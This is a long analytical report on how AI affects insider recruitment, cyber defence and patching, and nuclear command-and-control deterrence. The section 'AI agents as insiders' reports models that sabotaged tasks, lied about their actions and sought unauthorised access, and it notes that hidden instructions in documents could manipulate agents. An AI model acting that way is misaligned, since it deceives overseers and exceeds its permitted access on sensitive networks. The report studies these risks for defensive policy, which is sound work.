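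A nuclear command workforce would be much smaller than 100,000, so the list of flagged people would be shorter, but it would be no more accurate. In a group of 2,000 with the same proportions, one person would agree to be recruited. The test would flag about 101 people and would have a one in five chance of missing the only willing one. An intelligence service could investigate 101 people by traditional means without contacting any of them. AI would have saved the service from investigating the other 1,899, provided that it had somehow obtained the list of all 2,000.

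## Could AI help recruit an insider, and what would an insider add?

Unlike better software, an insider can supply knowledge of a secret system, a way across an air gap, and access that lasts for years. AI can write convincing messages and keep many conversations going at once, so it could help a foreign intelligence service approach more people. But there is no publicly known case of AI recruiting someone to betray a nuclear command system, and most Americans caught spying had volunteered.

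### What an insider supplies

Rodney Wilkinson gave the African National Congress (ANC) both knowledge and access when it was fighting South Africa's apartheid government. *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams's comparison of spies with insiders at nuclear sites, describes how he stole the blueprints of the Koeberg nuclear power station while working there as a contractor. The ANC then encouraged and trained him to sabotage the plant himself, and he took a second temporary job there to do it. The blueprints could help the ANC plan an attack, but it still needed someone with access to the plant to carry it out.

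An insider may also have helped Stuxnet reach Natanz. The journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who supplied information about the plant and helped get an early version of Stuxnet across the air gap. They relied on unnamed sources, and no government has confirmed the story. If it is true, the engineer provided the kind of access that the Americans lacked when they tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme.

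John Walker is the best-known example of lasting access. He was a US Navy communications specialist who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in the late 1960s and offered to sell the keys to the Navy's encrypted messages. The keys let the Soviets read the messages without breaking the codes. Walker later brought in a friend, his brother and his son, and the ring operated until the FBI arrested him in 1985. According to *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the Pentagon founded its personnel security research centre because of this case.

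Information from Christopher Cooke, deputy commander of a Titan nuclear missile crew, lost its value much sooner. He began phoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in late 1980, according to case summaries by DHRA, a Pentagon personnel agency. The Air Force took him into custody in May 1981. The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981) said his disclosures were reportedly so sensitive that they forced changes to the missiles' targets and codes.

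The Air Force couldn't tell what to change until Cooke talked to investigators. *Cooke v. Orser*, a United States Court of Military Appeals ruling, quotes the order of the general in charge: "we must find out what damage he has done to the country." Investigators promised Cooke immunity to get this information, so the court ordered the charges against him dismissed.

An attacker could use an insider's knowledge of a command network's layout for much longer than codes the insider provided. Once defenders discover the insider, they can replace the codes in days or weeks, but changing the layout takes longer.

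### Two recent cases

A stranger has obtained secrets from an employee of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, by writing to him online. David Slater, a retired Army officer who worked there as a civilian, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to conspiring to disclose national defence information. According to the Justice Department, he attended top-secret briefings on Russia's war in Ukraine in early 2022 and passed details to someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a woman living in Ukraine. The details concerned military targets and Russian capabilities, and nothing public suggests that he revealed anything about nuclear command.

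Peter Williams was the general manager of an American defence contractor's unit that developed exploits for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets. Over three years he had taken at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers included the Russian government. Prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million.

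As AI makes exploits easier to build, insiders like Williams will probably have less to offer a foreign state. People who can physically reach an isolated machine, or who know how a secret network works, will be worth more by comparison.

### Volunteers and recruits

Of 140 American spies in Defense Department figures, 87 (62%) volunteered. Relatives or friends brought in 24, as in the Walker ring, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 29. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in the 11 cases since 2000, nine people volunteered and two were recruited, but Herbig told the newspaper that 11 cases were too few to establish a trend.

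Some of the volunteers served in nuclear forces. In 1981 Michael Murphy, a sailor on a missile submarine, called the Soviet mission to the United Nations to propose a deal. In 1982 Brian Horton, who worked in a Navy branch that planned nuclear strikes, wrote to the Soviet embassy once and phoned it four times, offering information about the American nuclear war plan. DHRA's summaries indicate that neither man handed over any secrets.

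Even professionals could find such behaviour hard to believe. The United States Court of Military Appeals records that a senior Air Force counterintelligence official thought Cooke might be just a naive student, reasoning that spies don't walk in through the embassy's front door. Walker had walked in that way more than ten years before Cooke did.

If most spies volunteer, a foreign service's main difficulty is deciding whether a volunteer is genuine, not finding potential recruits. The Soviets reportedly stopped dealing with Cooke because they couldn't tell whether he was a trap. AI might help by checking a volunteer's story against years of online records, but a counterintelligence service could also use AI to invent such records.

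However, the figures cover only people who were caught. A volunteer usually has to contact an embassy, which the FBI may be watching, while an intelligence officer can recruit someone quietly. Recruits are therefore probably more common than the figures suggest. A state that needs access to one particular command post also can't rely on the right person volunteering.

Recruitment can take a lot of personal effort. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, William Bell managed radar projects at Hughes Aircraft and was short of money. Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer posing as a businessman, spent several months building a relationship with him. Bell eventually sold him secret documents for more than $150,000. An AI system might have noticed Bell's debts, but Zacharski would still have had to win his trust.

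### What AI changes about the approach

Foreign intelligence services were reaching many people with security clearances before AI could help them. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence in the United States, had advertised jobs at a fake consultancy. He told investigators that he received more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from American military and government personnel with clearances. In April 2025 American counterintelligence officials warned current and former government employees about similar approaches from supposed consultancies, recruiters and think tanks.

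AI companies have begun to report related misuse. In June 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to write and translate messages while posing as journalists and analysts. Two months later Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities at large American technology companies.

The North Koreans became employees themselves, so they didn't have to recruit anyone. Schouten's essay on nuclear command, *NC3 Insider Threats* (2019), calls this route "insertion". It would be hard to use for a job with nuclear duties, which requires a background investigation and work on site. It might work better at a company that writes commercial software later used in a military system.

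Fred Heiding and colleagues tested AI-written deceptive emails on 101 volunteers in 2024. An AI system researched each person and wrote them a personal message, and 54% clicked the link in it. Messages written by human experts did equally well, while 12% of people clicked the link in ordinary spam. AI therefore helps an attacker mainly by lowering the cost. But people click a link in a second without knowing that they are helping an attacker, so the trial is weak evidence on whether AI could get them to betray their employer knowingly.

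In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied longer attempts at persuasion. They ran almost 19,000 text conversations in which participants weren't told whether their partner was human. On British policy questions, the AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

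In a separate experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about a neutral topic, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Professional canvassers, whose firm had fundraised for the charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI seems to have outperformed the debaters because it provided more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied almost instantly. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

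This is weak evidence that AI could persuade someone to commit treason. The donors gave money they had only just received to a well-known charity, and risked nothing. An officer who agrees to spy risks years in prison and has to deceive family and colleagues. A long list of facts about how a donation helps children may well persuade someone to give 20 pence, but it's hard to see what facts would remove the fear of prison. The participants had also signed up for a paid study, whereas people with clearances are told to report strangers who take an interest in their work.

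A spy must also keep cooperating, but the effects in the study faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect after about four and a half months.

The study might also understate the danger. A recruiter would talk to a target many times, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effects last. A recruiter also needs only one person to agree, so the average effect matters less than the response of the most susceptible people.

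Slater's case suggests a more realistic use of AI. His correspondent only had to keep up a relationship in which he was willing to talk about his work, not win a debate about loyalty. Someone had to write those messages, but a language model could write them to hundreds of people at once, in fluent English and at any hour. Most of them would presumably lose interest or become suspicious, but the attempts would cost very little.

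AI also reduces the risk of the first contact. If a target reports a message from a fake account run from abroad, the intelligence service loses the account, but no officer goes to prison. The risk returns when the service needs to meet the person, pay them or give them a device to carry into a building. Sending messages to a whole workforce could also backfire, because the first few reports would alert everyone else.

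### Safeguards and their failures

A failed attempt to recruit an insider can expose the recruiter's own agents. In 1977 Hungarian intelligence agents contacted Janos Szmolka, a US Army warrant officer, while he was visiting his mother in Hungary. Szmolka reported them and became a double agent. The Hungarians paid him $3,000 for film of unclassified documents and offered $100,000 for secrets about weapons and codes. In 1982 the FBI arrested the man the Hungarians had sent to collect documents from Szmolka, and a court sentenced the courier to 15 years in prison.

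Besides relying on individuals to report approaches, the armed forces run personnel reliability programmes, which screen people before they are given nuclear duties and continue to observe them afterwards. Commanders can remove someone who develops a drinking problem, for example. Schouten cites a 1991 study of the submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, which then held 1,700 nuclear weapons. In one year the programme failed to detect the danger in four cases involving certified service members: one suicide, one murder-suicide and two murders. None of the cases involved spying, but the programme is supposed to notice people in serious distress.

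Initial screening can't catch people whose motives develop later, and motives have changed over the decades. Schouten reports that in a Pentagon study of American spies, 74% of those who began in the 1980s did it only for money, compared with 7% of those who began between 1990 and 2007. Of the later group, 57% had divided loyalties. A programme that screened mainly for debts would miss many of the later cases.

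Colleagues often see warning signs and don't report them. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had told fellow workers, "if a holy war comes, look out." Apparently none of them reported it. In 2014, an Air Force investigation at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana found that dozens of launch officers had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating without reporting it.

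Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage which found that supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour by 97% of the saboteurs beforehand. That behaviour may not have been enough to predict the sabotage, because defenders face the same base-rate problem as recruiters.

Two-person rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or other especially sensitive material. Camp and Williams think such a rule could have hindered Glenn Souther, who spied for the Soviet Union while working as a reservist at a Navy intelligence centre in 1984. The centre kept no record of who entered or left, so he went in at unusual hours to copy secrets. Horton had been working at the same centre when he contacted the Soviets two years earlier. Souther's former wife had reported him in 1982, but investigators dismissed her account.

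Two people can also act together, willingly or not. Opening the vault at the Northern Bank in Belfast took two managers. In 2004 robbers took their families hostage and forced them to help steal £26 million. Bunn and Sagan write that no nuclear security expert in one survey considered a group of insiders a highly credible threat, although such groups had committed about 10% of the crimes in one database.

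A two-person rule has two further weaknesses against a cyber operation. It can't stop someone from describing a system from memory after work. And if a technician loads an infected update, a colleague who is watching may see nothing unusual, because installing a clean update looks the same.

Intelligence agencies and armed forces also divide secrets into compartments, so each person sees only what their job requires. An attacker may then need several insiders to understand a whole system. Compartments work less well against people whose jobs cut across them, such as system administrators or the staff who handle encryption keys. Walker did so much damage partly because the keys he sold protected messages from many parts of the Navy.

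### AI agents as insiders

An AI agent can itself have the kind of access that makes an employee dangerous. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, notes that the Pentagon now runs AI models on classified networks. In tests, some models have sabotaged tasks, lied about their actions or tried to gain unauthorised access. Most American insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. The memo recommends testing models for such misbehaviour before they get access, then monitoring them continuously and being ready to withdraw their access.

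A model can't carry a device across an air gap or be blackmailed over its debts, so Pistillo and colleagues go too far in calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the one that people pose. They acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use than in tests designed to provoke them. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are more worrying in this respect because they affected real organisations. No public evidence shows that any government has given an AI agent such access inside a nuclear command system.

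An outsider might also manipulate an AI agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Many offices may use copies of the same model, so a trick that works on one copy may work on the others, whereas a foreign intelligence service has to recruit people one at a time.

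## Do defenders gain as much from AI as attackers?

Defenders who own their code can gain at least as much from AI as attackers, because they can search the code for flaws first and with better information. But they benefit only once a fix reaches the machines in use, and fixes have fallen far behind discoveries. The delay is probably worst in military systems, where engineers have to test and certify changes before crews can use them.

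### The defender's head start

The owner of a military system has the source code, the design documents and the real equipment, which an attacker has to steal or do without. The owner's engineers can also ask the people who wrote a program what it was supposed to do, which helps with flaws that no tool can confirm automatically. Defenders can try attacks repeatedly on a test copy of the system without risk to the live one, whereas an intruder who makes a mistake on a live network may set off an alarm.

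Defenders can also spend years looking for flaws before a crisis. They can replace a component without finding every flaw in it, and the replacement may ruin an attacker's preparations.

AI companies can temporarily widen this lead by giving defenders a new model before anyone else gets it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) estimated that many other companies would have models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

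### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more in June, including suppliers of power, water and communications. Anthropic said the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month, but it gave no total for how many they had repaired.

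The figures on repairs cover open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Most of the 37,966 had never reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first and outside firms had reviewed only 6,376.

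VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That is probably too low, since VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic. It found evidence of exploitation for only two of the 442. The backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities doesn't seem to have caused a wave of break-ins so far, although careful spies would leave little evidence.

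Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. They also have to reject false reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. According to VulnCheck, of the 34 that were public, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed the other nine. In October, Anthropic began letting maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which gets reports to them faster but gives them more of the work.

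Companies repair their own code more quickly. Customers of Claude Security, a product that uses one of Anthropic's public models, patched over 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. A defence ministry that owns its code is in a similar position, but it still has to approve each repair and get it to the field.

Other companies have started their own programmes. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, for which Red Hat and IBM have promised $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to find flaws in open-source software and distribute tested patches. The security company Chainguard has promised $50 million and 100 engineers, and wants to repair projects that nobody else maintains.

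### AI-written patches and the wait for repairs

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, as the systems in DARPA's contest did. Google DeepMind said in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, and that a person had reviewed each one. Many Glasswing partners now also use Mythos Preview to write patches.

A patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else. Engineers can easily check that an input no longer crashes a program, but it takes much longer to check that a radio still connects to every aircraft it serves. In a nuclear command system, a patch that sometimes blocked a valid order could do more harm than the flaw it removed. AI therefore saves much more time in writing patches than in testing them.

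Even after a patch exists, organisations take weeks to install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as those that let staff log in from home. The median repair took 32 days, and organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the flaws during the year. A Red Hat executive told TechTarget that, by his estimate, the largest American companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

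In June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave government agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that earlier deadlines had averaged two to three weeks. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws were urgent enough for the new deadline. A former CISA official doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the deadline. The order covers only civilian agencies, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026).

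There seems to be no public measurement of how long militaries take to patch their systems. The best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office's 2018 review, which describes a weapons programme that had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in earlier testing. Testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Lieutenant General Stanton, the Pentagon's network defence commander, said in September that cyber operators could no longer put off patches and upgrades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*).

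More staff might not solve the problem. *Federal vulnerability management is stuck. A patch wave is coming anyway* (2026), an opinion piece from Federal News Network, blames the chain of approvals. The official who approves a patch risks their career if it breaks something, so they have a reason to wait. The article also cites a tracker's average of under one day between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack. That average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited, but for those even a three-day deadline is too slow.

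### AI on American military networks

The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Mythos by May 2026 to find and patch flaws across the US government, according to CNA's *Pentagon deploys Anthropic's Mythos to patch cyber gaps*. It did so despite having declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and planning to stop using the company's products. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a Politico report that General Joshua Rudd has set up a task force to work out how to run AI models safely on the most highly classified networks. Neither article gives the number of flaws found or repaired.

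The Army has gone further and let AI agents work on its part of the Pentagon's network. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that Army Cyber Command first trained the agents in an isolated test environment and that people still check their work. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that no agent had strayed from its task so far and that he would gradually loosen the restrictions on them.

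Agents on a network also create new risks. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), an Army official warned that an adversary could attack the agents themselves. Stanton worries that an agent might change a setting and cut off a soldier's radio in combat. A similar mistake in a nuclear command system could block a launch order even without an enemy attack.

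Much less is public about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said the Pentagon was bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to its other uses. The Pentagon hasn't said which NC3 systems it has searched with AI or how many flaws it has fixed.

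AI that monitors a network for unusual activity may be as useful to defenders as AI that searches its code for flaws, because searching for flaws doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Hackers got into Cloud One, the Air Force's shared computing platform, earlier in 2026, and the Air Force noticed only during an upgrade. Two specialists quoted in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) said the hackers probably hadn't needed AI. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued for systems that can keep working during a break-in and recover quickly, but added that "you can't really recover if you don't even know that you've been attacked."

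### When one missed flaw is enough

An attacker may need only one flaw that the defender has missed. Suppose a defender has found and repaired 90% of the flaws in a program, and an attacker independently finds five. The chance that the defender has already repaired all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The attacker therefore still holds at least one usable flaw 41% of the time. An attacker who finds 20 flaws holds a usable one 88% of the time. The general formula is

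chance of a usable flaw = 1 − rⁿ

where n is the number of flaws the attacker finds and r is the chance that the defender has already repaired any given one of them.

The example assumes that the attacker is no more likely to find a repaired flaw than an unrepaired one. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and r will be higher than 90%. If the attacker uses a different model, or concentrates on code that the defender's tools handle badly, r will be lower. The effect is large even with only five flaws:

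| Chance that the defender has repaired each flaw the attacker finds | Chance that the attacker holds a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 99% | 5% |
| 90% | 41% |
| 50% | 97% |

When attackers and defenders find the same flaw, finding it helps the defenders only after the repair is in place, because the attackers can use the flaw until then.

Before AI agents, the overlap between the flaws that different people found seems to have been fairly small. In a 2017 study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used a different set of more than 4,300 flaws and estimated that a second person finds 15 to 20% of flaws within a year.

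AI may have increased the overlap between the flaws that different searchers find. In September Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In November VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates (about 23%) among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. But many people search popular open-source code at the same time, while few can search a secret military program. Its owner therefore can't count on outsiders to find the flaws its own tools miss.

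A launch order travels by several routes, so a state that wants to stop it must block all of them, while the defender needs only one to work. If there were four routes with completely separate software, and the attacker had a 41% chance of holding a usable flaw in each, it would have flaws in all four only about 3% of the time. If the four routes shared the vulnerable software, the figure would be 41%. In either case, the attacker would still have to reach the equipment.

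### Using AI to find insiders

Governments can also use software to look for employees who might betray them, and they have better records than a foreign recruiter has. By October 2021 the Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and staff review any alerts. Previously, investigators re-examined people only every five or ten years.

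Continuous vetting detects an arrest or a large debt sooner, but it can't detect a motive that leaves no record. It didn't stop Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guard member who posted classified documents online. His supervisors had warned him in 2022 about taking notes on secret material and looking up intelligence unrelated to his job, yet he kept his access. Software that monitored what he opened might have produced an alert earlier, but someone would still have had to act on it.

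Insider-detection software learns how each employee normally uses a computer and flags unusual behaviour. In a 2013 study funded by DARPA, Ted Senator and colleagues tested this on records from about 5,500 real computer users, into which a separate team had inserted simulated insider activity. The system ranked each person's activity on each day. The simulated activity appeared in its top 50 results about 65 times as often as it would have in a random selection. That is a good result, but real spies may behave differently from people imitating them.

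Many other researchers use artificial data from Carnegie Mellon University. In one popular version, 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious, a far higher proportion than in any real workforce. A test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would be right about 55% of the time when it flagged someone, compared with less than 1% in the earlier example of 100,000 people with clearances. High accuracy on the artificial data is therefore weak evidence that the software would work in practice. Language models could also read employees' messages for signs of trouble, but there are too few confirmed spies to test them properly.

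An employer can tolerate more false alarms than a recruiter because it can check someone's computer records without exposing itself. But each alarm still takes investigators' time, and a commander might remove a loyal officer from a small crew during the investigation.

The records are also a target. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and American officials blamed China. A system that ranked employees by their weaknesses would be even more useful to a foreign recruiter.

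Surveillance may also damage morale. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined results from 94 samples of workers and found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress without improving performance. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task. The researchers thought that monitoring made participants feel less responsible for their behaviour.

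These were mostly civilian workers, and people who accept nuclear duties expect more scrutiny. Heavy monitoring could still create some of the resentment it is meant to detect. It might also discourage people from seeking help with debt or depression, because they could lose their jobs if the problem were recorded.

### The offence-defence balance

Political scientists use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending. The more the balance favours attack, the more tempting it is to strike first. Scholars have argued about the balance in cyber conflict for decades, and most lean towards the view that it favours offence.

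*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments for each side from earlier research. For example, defenders can observe their own networks, and attackers have to get through every layer of protection. But attackers can choose when to strike and have less bureaucracy. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer. He calls his assessments preliminary, and he made them before Mythos Preview existed.

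Rebecca Slayton argued in 2017 that the balance between cyber offence and defence depends less on technology than on how well each side organises its people. She estimated that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. If she is right, AI will help whichever side adapts its procedures faster. That is discouraging for a military that takes months to approve a patch, although attackers can also be slow, since an intelligence service may need years to place an agent.

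Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that as both sides invest more in better tools, the advantage can shift from attackers to defenders. In their account, attackers benefit first because they find flaws that defenders have missed, but defenders later find and repair nearly all the flaws, leaving attackers little to find. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, predicted in April 2026 that attackers would benefit more in the near term, which is consistent with this argument (IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026)). Anthropic, which sells its models to defenders, hopes that defenders will eventually gain a permanent advantage.

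Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is most convincing for software whose owners can patch it quickly. Nuclear command systems could remain in the dangerous early phase for much longer, because they will mix old and new equipment for at least a decade. Their owners could find most of the flaws within a year and still need many years to repair them.

The argument also depends on whether defenders can run out of flaws to find. The Pentagon could test this by giving two teams the same program and comparing the flaws they find. If each team found 100 flaws and 50 were on both lists, a standard estimate would put the total at 100 × 100 / 50, or 200. Together the teams would have found 150 of them. If only 10 were on both lists, the estimate would be 1,000, and most flaws would still be available to an attacker. The teams would need to use different models and methods, because two copies of the same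 model would probably miss the same flaws and make the estimate too low.

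## What would faster cyber operations do to nuclear deterrence?

Faster cyber operations probably wouldn't let one nuclear power disarm another, because the attacker would have to be almost certain that no retaliation would follow, and a cyber attack can't provide that certainty. Faster operations could still make nuclear war more likely. A government that fears for its command system may give more people the authority to launch or leave itself less time to decide, while one that thinks it can disable a rival's system may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

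### Second-strike capability

A state has a second-strike capability if it can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. When two rivals both have second-strike capabilities, starting a nuclear war would be suicidal for either. States protect this capability by making their weapons hard to destroy all at once. The United States spreads its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can drive away and hide.

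On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani lists three ways a state could deny a rival a second strike: destroy all the rival's weapons, disable its nuclear command system (NC3), or build missile defences good enough to stop any that survived. Hacking matters mainly for disabling NC3.

An attacker needs to be nearly certain of success because even a small failure would be catastrophic. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's co-author, says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a state has eight submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so at least one survives about 34% of the time. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 99%, at least one still survives about 8% of the time.

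Strategists disagree about whether an attack that prevents only some retaliation is worthwhile. Winter-Levy says most academics hold that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A cyber attack that stopped half of a rival's launch orders would be worthless on the academics' view but valuable on the government's. The threat to deterrence therefore depends partly on what leaders believe, which technical tests cannot determine.

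### Preventing retaliation

An attacker using only hacking to prevent retaliation would have to block every route a launch order could take. The earlier example of four routes treated their software as either completely separate or completely shared, but a defender may not know which.

Suppose a command system has five links, any one of which can carry the order, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of cutting each. The chance that all five fail is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

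Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all five links contain the same flaw, and that the attacker can use it to cut them all together. The general formula is

chance that every link fails = s + (1 − s) × pⁿ

where s is the chance of a usable shared flaw, p is the chance of cutting each link separately, and n is the number of links. Here it gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or about 13%. The defender could try to bring this down in several ways:

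| System | Chance that every link fails |
|---|---|
| Five links, no shared flaw | 3% |
| Five links, 10% chance of a shared flaw | 13% |
| Same, but each link is half as easy to cut | 10% |
| Same, but with ten links instead of five | 10% |

Strengthening every link or doubling their number helps only slightly, because neither removes the shared flaw. Using different software in each link would bring the figure back to 3%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever there are several links and a shared flaw is at all likely.

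A weakness can frighten the state that has it even when it is far too small to tempt an attacker. An attack with a 13% chance of blocking a launch order is hopeless for the attacker, since the order would get through 87% of the time. But the defender would be alarmed to learn that its deterrent had a 13% chance of failing.

Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks most writing on cyber operations and nuclear deterrence overlooks how nuclear command networks fit together. Her *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) draws on the mathematics of networks. The internet can lose a very large number of machines at random and keep working because traffic has many other routes, but a network with a few big hubs can fail after losing only one or two of them. States still build hubs because they are efficient and keep control of nuclear weapons in few hands.

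Schneider separates three ways in which nuclear weapons might come into use. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to use them as part of a strategy. In inadvertent escalation, a conventional war threatens one side's nuclear forces without anybody intending it, and that side responds with nuclear weapons. In an accident, nobody with authority has decided to use them at all. She then asks which of these is most likely for each kind of network:

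| | A few large hubs | Many small nodes and routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accident |
| Nuclear only | Deliberate escalation | Most resilient, but slowest and most expensive |

The "nuclear only" row shows a surprising risk in separating nuclear networks from conventional ones. Schneider reasons that an attacker who knows exactly what a network does, and that it depends on a few hubs, can be more confident about the result of attacking it. Separation would therefore be safe only if the nuclear network also had plenty of alternative routes.

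Schneider thinks modern warning networks have become harder to blind by attacking their sensors, because they combine data from many kinds of sensor, but more dependent on the centres that process the data. She considers command centres the most dangerous targets and the hardest to reach. Her table contains hypotheses that she illustrates with examples but doesn't test or assign probabilities to, so it is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how likely a war is.

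### If the leadership is cut off

Even an attacker who completely silenced a government might not prevent retaliation, because some states have arranged for it in advance. One example is the British prime minister's sealed instructions, known as "letters of last resort". Lalwani explains that submarine commanders open them if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The commanders therefore don't need to receive an order that an attacker could block.

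The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how the system worked once switched on. Perimeter used radiation, earthquake and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker.

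On the podcast, Winter-Levy says the Soviets designed Perimeter to retaliate automatically, but Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous, and pimpale, who blogged about AI and nuclear first strikes, says a person made the final decision. According to pimpale, a retired Soviet general told an interviewer that planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but rejected it as too likely to start a war by accident. Russia reportedly still uses Perimeter.

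American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also gave some commanders authority to launch in certain circumstances. Whether any commander has such authority today is secret.

These arrangements make a disarming attack less attractive, because the attacker can't know exactly what will happen after the leadership goes silent. But they also create a danger. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, it hands over authority only after both an explosion and a dead link. An intruder who cut the link for some other reason would remove one of those safeguards, and a false sensor reading would then leave the launch decision to the official in the bunker.

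### Delaying retaliation and causing doubt

An attacker who can't stop retaliation might still slow it down. In pimpale's analysis, an attacker can destroy many missiles in their silos by delaying any step of launch on warning, from the sensors to the launch crews, for long enough.

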